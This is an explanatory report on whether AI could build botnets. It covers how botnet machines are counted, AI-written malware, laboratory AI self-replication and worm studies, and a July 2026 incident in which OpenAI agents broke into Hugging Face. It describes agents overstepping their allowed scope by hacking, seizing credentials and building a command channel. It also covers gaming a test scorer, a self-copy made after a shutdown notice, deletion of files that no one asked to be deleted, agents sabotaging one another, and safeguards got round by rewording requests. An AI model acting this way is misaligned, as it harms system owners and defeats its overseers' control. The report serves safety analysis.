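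The size of the overcount depended heavily on the country. Germany had 325,816 addresses but 24,413 machines, or more than 13 addresses per machine. The United States had about half as many addresses as Germany but more than twice as many machines. One machine used 694 addresses in ten days. Counting addresses also missed some machines, because the computers in a home or office often share one public address. In one group of such computers, 9,336 bots shared 2,753 addresses.

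Over an hour, the bot count was only 1.3% lower than the address count, because few machines changed address that quickly. Over a day, the address count was 36.5% too high.

### Machines ever infected and machines online now

Even a perfect count of Torpig would have produced two very different sizes. It infected 182,800 machines over the ten days, but on average only 48,532 were in contact with the server at once. Two years earlier, Abu Rajab and colleagues had argued that nobody had properly defined "botnet size". They called the total number of infected machines the footprint and the number connected at once the live population. The footprint is how many machines need cleaning, and the live population indicates how many could carry out an order at a given moment.

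A botnet's footprint can be far larger than its live population. Researchers who tracked chat-channel botnets report, under the heading *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, that footprints could exceed 100,000 machines while live populations were normally a few thousand. One reason was that the chat servers could handle only a limited number of bots at a time.

Counting by identifier, which worked for Torpig, was not reliable for those botnets. The largest had more than 450,000 bots when measured by the names they used in the channels, but about 100,000 when measured by address. Operators sometimes ordered their bots to open extra connections under new names. According to the paper's *Challenges and Caveats* section, 20 botnets with a combined footprint of nearly 130,000 bots created 2,383,500 such clones, or about 18 per bot. Operators also temporarily lent bots to one another's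 networks, so the same machine could appear in two totals. An identifier is therefore useful only if it is tied to the hardware, or to something else that an operator can't multiply at will.

The estimates for Kimwolf have similar problems. XLab took over one of its control domains and saw 2.7 million addresses in three days in December 2025. It warned that this did not mean 2.7 million devices, and estimated that there were more than 1.8 million. On the busiest day it saw 1.83 million addresses, because someone had disabled other control servers and their bots connected to XLab's instead. XLab calls its estimate conservative because it could see only part of the botnet, but a daily count of addresses also includes some devices twice. If Kimwolf's overcount was the same as Torpig's, 1.83 million addresses would mean about 1.34 million devices, and XLab's estimate would be right only if XLab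 had missed nearly half a million more. It may well have missed that many, since Krebs on Security (2026) reports that another company, Synthient, saw more than two million.

### The AI-written program that Darktrace caught

*AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, February 2026) describes a small campaign whose machine count came from an unusual source. Bill and Jones work for Darktrace, a security company that runs honeypots worldwide. One posed as a carelessly configured server on which anyone could start a program. An intruder used it to run a script that looked for websites with a recently discovered flaw, broke into them and installed software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero.

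Bill and Jones think that an AI model wrote the script. It contained far more explanatory comments than malware usually does, and a statement that it was for education and research only, which suggests that the attacker used that excuse to get past the model's safeguards. An AI-text detector also classified the script as AI-written, though with only 76% confidence, according to Security Buzz's *How a Single AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet*. This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have written or heavily edited it in the same style.

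Bill and Jones worked out the botnet's size from the attacker's mining account. Monero hides its users' balances, but the attacker's mining pool publishes statistics for each account, and the script contained the account's address. The pool listed 91 "workers", so they concluded that the attacker had infected 91 machines. Total earnings were about £5, at £1.33 a day.

This is better than a count of addresses, because each worker is a miner that was reporting to the pool. But it is accurate only if each worker is one hijacked machine. The attacker's own computer, or machines from an earlier campaign that paid into the same account, could be among them. The pool's statistics also don't show how many different people owned the 91 machines.

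Very little is known about the human attacker. The connection to the honeypot came from a home internet address in India. Bill and Jones think it plausible that the attacker was working from home, but the address could also have been a relay, and they warn against treating it as confirmed attribution. The script was hosted under the username "hackedyoulol", which GitHub has since banned. Unusually for malware of this kind, the script could not copy itself from the honeypot to similar servers, so the attacker probably ran a separate spreading program from a central machine.

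Security Buzz's headline calls the result a botnet built by a single AI prompt. Darktrace's account doesn't use the word "botnet", which may not fit. The 91 machines all earned money for one person, but they received their work from a public mining pool, and the account doesn't show that the attacker had a channel for sending them other commands. The available evidence indicates that an AI model wrote the tool and a person used it to run the campaign.

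### What might change if an AI ran the network

The closest thing to direct observation is the intrusions that Darktrace connects with ARTEX, the attack software in the FBI's alert. Darktrace bases this connection on shared servers and behaviour, so an AI agent may not have carried out every step. In one customer's network, according to Darktrace's *Agentic attacks in the wild* (2026), a machine began making suspicious encrypted connections to a known control server on 23 October. Regular check-ins followed the next day, and scanning of the internal network came later. A human attacker would have left much the same signs.

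In another of the intrusions, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, Darktrace saw no command traffic, only the listing of keys and activity under the identities of applications. If a botnet worked like that, its owner could presumably send commands through the cloud provider's own controls, so there would be no control domain to take over.

Beyond these cases, there are mostly predictions. An AI agent could break into each machine in a different way, as the laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built does, and rewrite the bot program each time so that no two copies matched. Ten honeypots might then record what looked like ten unrelated break-ins. This would make the network harder to recognise, but bots under common control still have to receive their orders somehow, and investigators could connect them through that channel.

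An agent could also spread slowly, without the heavy scanning that let researchers trace Mirai's growth. If it took over 50 routers a day from a list of likely targets, it would produce very little scanning traffic. Slow growth would also make the machines harder to count, because the investigator would need records covering weeks, and changing addresses distort a count most over long periods.

The bots might also contact a commercial AI service for instructions. To someone watching the network, this would look like a connection to a company with millions of legitimate customers. The AI company would be better placed to notice, since it receives the requests and can see which account they come from. Investigators who looked for the bots by searching for devices that use AI services would risk repeating the Eleven11bot mistake, because many uninfected devices now use them too.

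None of the incidents described here shows a botnet that spread slowly or hid among the customers of an AI service. Security companies also have a commercial reason to stress these possibilities. Darktrace, for example, sells software that looks for unusual behaviour and recommends this approach as the answer to AI-written malware. It may be right, but the campaign it caught in February used a known flaw and paid into an account that anyone could look up.

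### Which thresholds someone could measure

The counting method determines whether anyone could verify that a botnet met a threshold of 50 machines, like the one in the Metaculus question. The table applies the ratios found by Stone-Gross and colleagues and by Böck and colleagues to a log of 50 addresses.

| Source of the ratio | Period of the log | Machines that 50 addresses would represent |
|---|---|---|
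| Torpig | One hour | 49 |
| Volunteers' measuring devices | One day | 44 |
| Torpig | One day | 37 |
| Volunteers' measuring devices | One week | 24 |
| Volunteers' measuring devices | 28 days | 10 |
| Torpig | Ten days | 7 |
| Torpig, Germany only | Ten days | 4 |
| Torpig bots in the group that shared addresses | Ten days | 170 |

So a threshold of 50 machines is well within the methods' error if an investigator has only a list of addresses collected over a week or more. Correcting for changing addresses helps little at this scale, because the correction is made separately for each network and the simple formula for its margin of error needs more than 30 addresses from each. Fifty machines might be spread across 40 networks. Researchers and onlookers can also inflate a small count. The Torpig team removed 114 of them, which was negligible beside a total of 182,800 but would be enough to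 pass a threshold of 50 with no infected machines at all.

An investigator with records from inside the botnet can easily count 50 machines. TrendAI knew that the botnet in the dental clinic had eight computers because it had the operator's logs. The travel firm's control server would list its 4,000 routers, probably with an identifier for each. The threshold can therefore stay at 50 if the rule requires such records, hardware identifiers or an examination of the machines. Where only addresses are available, requiring something like 500 in a single hour would be safer, a round number that leaves room for onlookers and duplicates. The Eleven11bot figures show that no threshold protects against a mistaken signature, so someone should also have confirmed the infection on a sample of the devices.

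The rule should also require the 50 machines to be online at the same time. A botnet that infects two routers a day and loses two a day would have infected 50 in total within a month, but might never be able to send commands to more than a handful at once.

A week seems a workable duration because it includes both working days and a weekend. The Torpig researchers saw the number of infected machines online rise and fall every day as people switched their computers on and off, so the rule could require hourly counts at different times of day, with at least one count reaching 50 on each of seven days. As with Mirai, the 50 machines need not be the same ones throughout.

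Counting the machines does not establish that anyone still controls them, as Conficker showed. Some of the bots XLab counted on its record day had just lost their usual servers. Investigators are more likely to find evidence of control by keeping a captured bot running. XLab recorded 1.7 billion attack commands from Kimwolf in three days of November 2025, before XLab took over the domain. A good case would combine orders observed on a captured bot with a count from a sinkhole or the control server, though neither would identify who or what had issued the orders.

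The number of owners is the hardest figure to determine from network records. An address usually identifies an internet provider, and the 50 machines behind it could belong to one company or to 50 households. But an investigator doesn't need a complete list of owners to apply a rule that requires ten, as the Metaculus question effectively does. With help from the internet providers, the investigator could contact victims until they had confirmed ten separate owners.

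## Laboratory experiments with AI that spreads itself

Researchers who test self-spreading AI in a laboratory don't have these counting problems, because they own every machine and can look inside it. But nothing they have built is a botnet, because the machines' owners consented. In all four main lines of work, the researchers also supplied the goal, by either telling the AI to copy itself or building it to spread. The results show which steps towards a botnet an AI system can take without help, and how easy the conditions have to be for it to succeed.

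### Copying to a machine the AI may use

In the simplest version of the task, the AI copies itself without having to break into a computer. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai first tested two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, by telling each to replicate itself and then not intervening. According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

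Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, with ten trials each. The agent had to get a working copy of itself running in a second container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The researchers gave it the credentials to request that container but no procedure for making the copy, and they left some necessary software off the list of requirements. A trial counted as a success only if both the model and the agent program around it were running in the new container and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The two best models the team names each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model small enough for a mid-range personal computer succeeded in three.

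OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could complete few of the steps involved. Pan and colleagues think those companies didn't draw out everything their models could do. That is plausible, but Pan and colleagues also made the task easier by putting both containers on one physical server and giving the agent permission to use the second. Each trial ended when the first copy answered, so the main test doesn't show whether copies would have made further copies.

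### Breaking in before copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research added hacking to the copying task. They told an agent to break into a named server, find login details there, and install a full copy of a model and its agent software. Each server ran a web application with one planted, fairly easy flaw that gave access to the login details for the whole machine. The servers had no defences. Euronews (2026) described the work as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The Fudan team had already demonstrated the copying, so the new part was combining it with hacking.

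Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, the largest Qwen model tested, produced a working copy in 9 of the 47 runs in which it accepted the task. It refused in another 77 runs, often because it classified the task as unauthorised access. A smaller, newer Qwen model succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, but it was installing Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own.

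The large Qwen model was better at breaking in than at copying itself. It took full control of the server in 30 of 47 runs. In 15 of those 30 runs, it started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying, and that agent finished the job nine times. The researchers mostly blame such late failures on transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory.

To find out whether copies could spread further, the team saved a successful copy and started many new runs from it. Against a second server, 10 of 114 runs produced a working copy. Against a third, the model refused 327 times, and 6 of the 94 runs that went ahead produced a working copy. At those rates, even if no copy refused, a chain that made one attempt at each server would get through all three about once in a thousand tries, though a real worm could keep trying.

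The smaller Qwen model did complete such a chain. The researchers started it once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This is the team's best evidence that copies can spread unattended, but the researchers had set up each machine so that the next target was already available under a familiar name. The same model had also failed in two-thirds of its attempts on a single server, so one run of three successful steps doesn't show how often another would succeed.

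In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls the result "a worm with a planner attached". That seems accurate, but such a worm is roughly what someone would need to build a botnet. The researchers argue that the trend matters more than the present limits. On the same easy server, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. All of the gain came in copying and installing the model, since the oldest model had already taken full control of the server in every run. The trend therefore doesn't show models getting better at breaking in, and Air and colleagues concede that real web applications rarely expose login details the way this server does. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are both vulnerable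 and powerful enough to run the model.

### Finding a way through a whole network

Guan and colleagues designed a worm to find its own targets and take over as many machines as possible without human help. They released it from one machine into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, which included servers, workstations and connected devices. Every target had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password. The worm ran on an open model published in 2025 that fits on a single powerful graphics processor.

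In 15 week-long runs, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and started copies of itself on 20.4. The copies spread further, typically through five generations and at most seven. (The paper gives the exploited share of the network as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified.) The worm could also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, because the researchers let it look up published advisories. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with such flaws.

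Most break-in attempts failed, usually because the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm still spread because copies elsewhere in the network retried the machines where earlier attempts had failed. This was slow, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network.

Humans did more of the work in advance than the word "autonomous" suggests. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install its own software, so the researchers packaged the procedure into ready-made tools. With these, it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had broken into. In the main runs, the worm's model ran on the researchers' own graphics processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The claim that it can sustain itself on stolen computing power therefore combines the results of two experiments. The inference is reasonable,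 but a week-long run on captured processors alone would be better evidence.

Of the four projects, this one had the structure closest to a botnet's. The copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and they shared the passwords they found. If the owners had not consented, there would have been a good case that those machines were under common control, even with no central server.

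The agent also rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers had not told it to improve itself. Because the agent's logs might no longer be trustworthy, the researchers checked each machine directly. An investigator of a real incident could face the same problem on machines they don't own.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, finds the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It notes that installing patches, dividing up a network and cancelling stolen passwords would still block the worm's routes. Guan and colleagues reply that they left out stealth deliberately, and that the limits belong to their prototype, not to this type of threat. Leaving out stealth was reasonable, since nobody should want them to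 have built a stealthier worm, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have operated covertly.

### Running on cheap household devices

The Palisade and Toronto experiments depended on expensive processors, which few household devices have. Anthropic's study, published on 12 October 2026, tested whether an AI could do without them. In one part, Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 TV boxes. *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account of the study on the political site Freedom Bunker, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If an attack on one new device took 300 queries to the model and each answer was 500 tokens long, the boxes would need about four and a half days to produce the 150,000 tokens. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) likewise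 reports that parts of the process could take days on such hardware.

A separate test covered the full cycle of finding a device, getting onto it, starting a model there and moving on to the next device. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight test machines in four of five runs. It was the only open model tested that could finish the cycle, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

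The researchers made the machines trivial to get into by leaving their network ports unlocked, and they call the result an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2, the large model that directed the spread, was also too big to run on the devices. It ran on a separate server, and switching off that one server would presumably have stopped the spread.

Smaller models could do parts of the job. One with 9 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware but couldn't complete the cycle. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a simulated evolution in which each copy left notes for its successors on what had worked. The small model's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. Anthropic predicts that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one that fits on cheap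 devices could complete the whole cycle by the end of 2026.

Several specialists found the set-up too easy. Michael Bailey told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to arrive eventually, but objected that Anthropic had used an emulated network and a trivial way in. He did not think it had shown "in a compelling way" that AI can automate the work of adapting malware. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Other specialists were closer to Anthropic's view. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry in about the summer of 2027, only some months later than Anthropic.

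According to the Russian article, Anthropic skipped the break-in because earlier research had already shown that small models could do it. That is partly right. The Palisade team's smaller Qwen model, which has 27 billion parameters and is about the size of the one that ran on the TV boxes, did break into easy targets, but it was running at full speed on a data-centre processor. That result doesn't show whether it could do the same at 0.39 tokens a second, with connections timing out while it generated its next command.

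The table shows which abilities each study tested.

| | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Found its own targets** | No | No | Yes, all of them vulnerable | Yes, among eight machines |
| **Broke in** | No, it had access | Yes, through one easy flaw per server | Yes, through varied flaws | No, the way in was open |
| **Installed the model that was directing it** | Yes | Yes, for the Qwen models | Yes, in a separate test | No, it installed a smaller one |
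| **Copies spread further** | Not in the main test | Yes, in a chain of three | Yes, up to seven generations | Apparently not on their own |
| **Ran on cheap devices** | No | No | Only with help from a stronger machine | Yes, in a separate test |

No column has an unqualified yes in every row. Combining the parts is itself hard, though someone might well do it soon. The Palisade agents could usually break in and sometimes copy the model, but most of their runs failed between those two steps.

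### What would get in the way outside the laboratory

Patched machines are the most obvious obstacle for the worm that Guan and colleagues built. In the experiments, there was always a vulnerability to find. On an ordinary network, the worm would spend many hours on machines it could never enter, and it would meet security software that might notice its repeated attempts. The results don't show how much this would slow it down.

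The bigger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Some of the Palisade agents, without any suggestion from the researchers, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site instead. Air and colleagues argue that defenders could easily overlook such transfers, because companies that work with AI move big models around all the time. This argument is good for servers with powerful processors but weak for household devices such as televisions. According to TechRadar, Anthropic observed that a payload of several gigabytes arriving at a household device, or unusual traffic between such devices, would leave a noticeable trace. An AI worm therefore could not both spread quickly and stay hidden.

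Stolen household devices would also supply little computing power. A botnet the size of Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 specialised AI chips, according to the Russian article, so each of its many copies of a model would run extremely slowly. Breaking into a data centre would provide more power. Anthropic suggests that future systems might do this, but its experiments did not show a system doing it.

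The machines are also unreliable. People unplug TV boxes, and a restart removes some kinds of malware, such as Mirai. If the model needs 15 boxes, and each is online 95% of the time independently of the others, all 15 will be online together only 46% of the time (0.95^15). Storing spare pieces of the model on extra boxes would help, but each working copy would then require capturing more machines.

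Internet providers could slow the worm further by cutting off infected customers. According to the Russian article, one such effort removed 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. An AI that doubles its numbers every few days might struggle to spread faster than it is removed, although Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to such defences.

Most of these obstacles matter much less to an AI that controls stolen machines from a server elsewhere, as the travel firm's agent does. It would still have to break into the machines, so patching would still help. But the slowness of the TV boxes doesn't show that an AI-built botnet is far off, because it mainly hinders an AI that runs on the stolen machines themselves, which is the harder way to build one.

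### Whether a model would spread without being told to

Air and colleagues distinguish between the ability to self-replicate and the tendency to do it, and they measured only the ability. They cite findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and over that period it saw no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its evaluations.

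Pan and colleagues report one case of self-replication that they describe as happening without explicit instruction. They notified an agent that it would be shut down and replaced, and asked it to keep the system and its ongoing processes running during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another server. Nobody had told it to do that, but the request to keep the system running comes close, and the notice mentioned self-replication as the reason for the replacement. This is an example of a pressured goal, from a single trial in which the agent already had access to the second machine.

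Another of their tests is perhaps more worrying, although replication was the assigned task. When the target had too little disk space, the agent deleted existing files to make room, which the researchers had not asked it to do. An agent that treats somebody's files as an obstacle to its task might treat somebody's router password the same way.

The refusals in the Palisade experiments are evidence to the contrary, since the models often recognised a break-in as something they shouldn't do. But rewording the request as a hacking exercise or a safety test could get round the refusals. A model can also recognise a break-in more easily when the order names it. The same model might accept a request for hotel prices and, three days later, not object to a break-in it had devised itself as a step in that task.

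ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which three groups of Claude agents shared a virtual machine. Each group was told to convert the same software into a different programming language, and the groups began to sabotage one another in competition for the workspace. According to Kovacs, writing in SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that trust and coordination between agents don't emerge naturally as individual models get smarter. Conflicting orders were enough to produce attacks that nobody had requested. However, the agents had no need to capture outside machines, and a botnet requires much more cooperation than these agents showed.

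A better test would give an agent a lawful job, block the lawful way of doing it, and put the agent on a network with poorly protected machines that belong to someone else. The researchers would not mention hacking or copying, and would run the test enough times to measure how often the agent took over the machines and whether it kept control of them. Irregular's office simulation, in which agents with routine tasks turned to hacking, comes closer to this than any of the four replication studies.

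## The break-ins of 2026 that nobody ordered

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to, when the permitted way of finishing their job was closed. The job was itself a hacking exercise, so the episode is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. It is still the best-documented break-in of its kind. OpenAI published a technical report, Hugging Face gave a first account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

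### The task and the agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent had to get into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. According to METR, the agents were clearly instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

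Many of the tasks couldn't be done that way. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of them, or 22%. ExploitGym's developers estimated that roughly 30% to 40% were impossible. Both figures could be right if models sometimes got a correct flag by a route the developers didn't intend.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

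Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible, used the store to leave a request for help, and others replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments posted there while it was active.

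Agents had started leaving each other notes before the July test. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the same store asking whether anyone had a copy. Other agents began leaving notes the next day. OpenAI later found that some of its models had learned to improvise channels like this in training, which had rewarded them for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the company's failure to act on such signs among the report's main revelations.

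### What they reached at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent made a Hugging Face server return private files. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. At around 16:00 UTC that day, one of them ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

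OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 "workers", the units of Hugging Face's system that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines and administrator-level access to one connected cluster. They started a highly privileged program of their own in another cluster. They also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They proposed a change to the company's code in one repository under a bland, misleading description, but the change never went into use.

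The damage to customers was small by comparison. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later statement that the only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The intruders also read some records of search queries. Agents with this much access could have done far more harm. At least one noted in its reasoning that a credential it held could reboot or delete running machines, and that using it this way would carry huge ethical risks. It kept investigating with stolen credentials but, as far as METR could tell, didn't delete or reboot anything.

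### The control channel and how long it lasted

On the evening of 11 July an agent built what OpenAI calls a lightweight command-and-control tool. It put a small program on captured workers. The program checked a public page on Hugging Face's site every five seconds, carried out any new order and posted the result there. This is the ordinary structure of a centrally controlled botnet, except that the server was a page on the victim's site. Before it knew whose agents they were, Hugging Face also described the attackers' command and control as moving itself between public services.

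Hundreds of agents shared the board, so the network had no single herder. The agents developed rules under which an agent could claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and went ahead when no one objected within about 40 seconds. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, much as Gameover ZeuS's operators signed their orders. At least 19 agents published keys, though one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it carefully. The signatures identified the sender of messages between agents but did not protect the captured workers from forged orders.

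According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruders spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its systems. That fits the period from the first disclosed files early on 11 July to the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. On this record, they can't have controlled the workers for much more than 46 hours, because that control began with the first command at around 16:00 on 11 July.

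The activity was also uneven. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 recovered actions on 11 July, about 44% of the total, and 1,130 on 13 July, when the attackers' work included attempts to keep their access. The number fell partly because a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, then removed what they had left behind and rebuilt the compromised machines.

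### Why the agents did it

All the investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass their test, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, and the five datasets fit that explanation. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concludes that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had inferred from ExploitGym's published paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they tried to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer was built. OpenAI had never switched on a transcript check. As METR understands it, the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

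METR had AI reviewers label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
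| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reviewers judged that the scorer was the main motive for around 60% of these agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. These figures are uncertain because METR's staff had no time to check the labels in detail, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain both a solution and a clue about scoring. The reviewers were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that they misled it. METR's account of the motives still deserves more weight than Hugging Face's, because METR could read the agents' stated reasons, while Hugging Face had to infer motives from actions alone.

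The third row matters most for the botnet question. Two-thirds of the agents had some interest in acquiring infrastructure or credentials in general, beyond any particular file. An agent that seeks computers because they are useful is closer to a bot herder than one that seeks to read a document. But the agents sought these resources to beat the scorer, and METR found no sign that they planned to use the servers for anything else.

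The agents were willing to end their own runs for the "collective" as part of the same search for information about the scorer. One agent that still had a very large budget was reluctant to stop early until others persuaded it that its own chances were already poor. METR was not asked to investigate how this willingness arose.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. It relied on Hugging Face's account, in which Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. Carreira may be right, but METR later found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's claim. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it.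 We should continue."

Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. One decided to stay out because the activity was malicious. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, though the agents were willing to use a hacked machine. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none tried to.

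### Whether it was a botnet

An AI system made the decisions, and it had no permission from Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion to the police as an attack. Finding the first credentials in public did not entitle the agents to use them.

The number of machines is unclear. The 41 workers were containers, and several containers can run on one physical computer, so 41 is probably an upper limit on the number of computers. OpenAI doesn't say how many workers were responding at the same time. Even if each worker counts as one machine, the total is below the 50 in the Metaculus question on self-replication. One stolen credential also let an agent list about 54 destinations in Hugging Face's systems, but being able to list a system doesn't mean the agent could control it.

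Nearly all the machines the agents controlled belonged to Hugging Face. The exception was a container that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, which the agents had controlled since the morning of 9 July. A botnet can exist inside one company, so this doesn't stop the attack from counting as one, but it would fail any rule that requires ten separate owners.

That rented container is in some ways the most botnet-like part of the story. At Hugging Face the agents mostly targeted the contents of the servers, but they used the container itself as a base from which to reach the internet, relay requests, store results and launch the attack on Hugging Face. They held it for about four days, twice as long as they held the workers. A criminal would use a hijacked machine in much the same way, though one container is not a network.

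The workers were under common control, since they received commands from the same page. That control wasn't lasting by most standards. A rule requiring a week of control would exclude this case, and even without Hugging Face's intervention, the agents probably wouldn't have kept the workers much longer, because the agents' own runs were ending. The small program on each worker contained no model and could only wait for commands, so it couldn't have decided what to do next once the agents had gone.

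The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. None of them copied its model to Hugging Face, so the attack was not self-replication, and OpenAI could in principle have stopped it by ending the test. But OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Events on OpenAI's own systems suggest how control could last without a program on every machine. Agents obtained administrator rights over the internal software store on 26 June, and OpenAI took that installation offline on 5 July. Other agents got the same rights over its replacement on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across key material that the earlier ones had left behind, used it to become administrators, and went on to gain control of a whole cluster. When responders cleared the systems on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.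 No single agent kept its access for long, but each group made it easier for the next to get in. An investigator who looked only for a program still running on the machines would have missed this persistence.

Calling this second episode a botnet would be a stretch, because the machines belonged to OpenAI, which ran the agents, and people usually worry about botnets made of other people's computers. But OpenAI hadn't given the agents permission to take over its systems, and the agents could still have used those systems against others even though OpenAI owned them.

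No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The 25 agents that cited an assignment had received it from another agent, and an order from one AI system to another isn't a human instruction unless a person began the chain. On the ladder of instructions, the case falls between a plain goal and a broken prohibition, because the agents knew that only one route was allowed but nobody had specifically told them to leave Hugging Face alone. The break-ins therefore count as done without human instruction. Whether the agents also departed from OpenAI's purpose is part of the old argument about the word "rogue". OpenAI says in a shorter summary that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

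Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the law used to convict Robert Morris. The court treated Morris's access as intentional, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test, and the warnings it missed suggest it was careless. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

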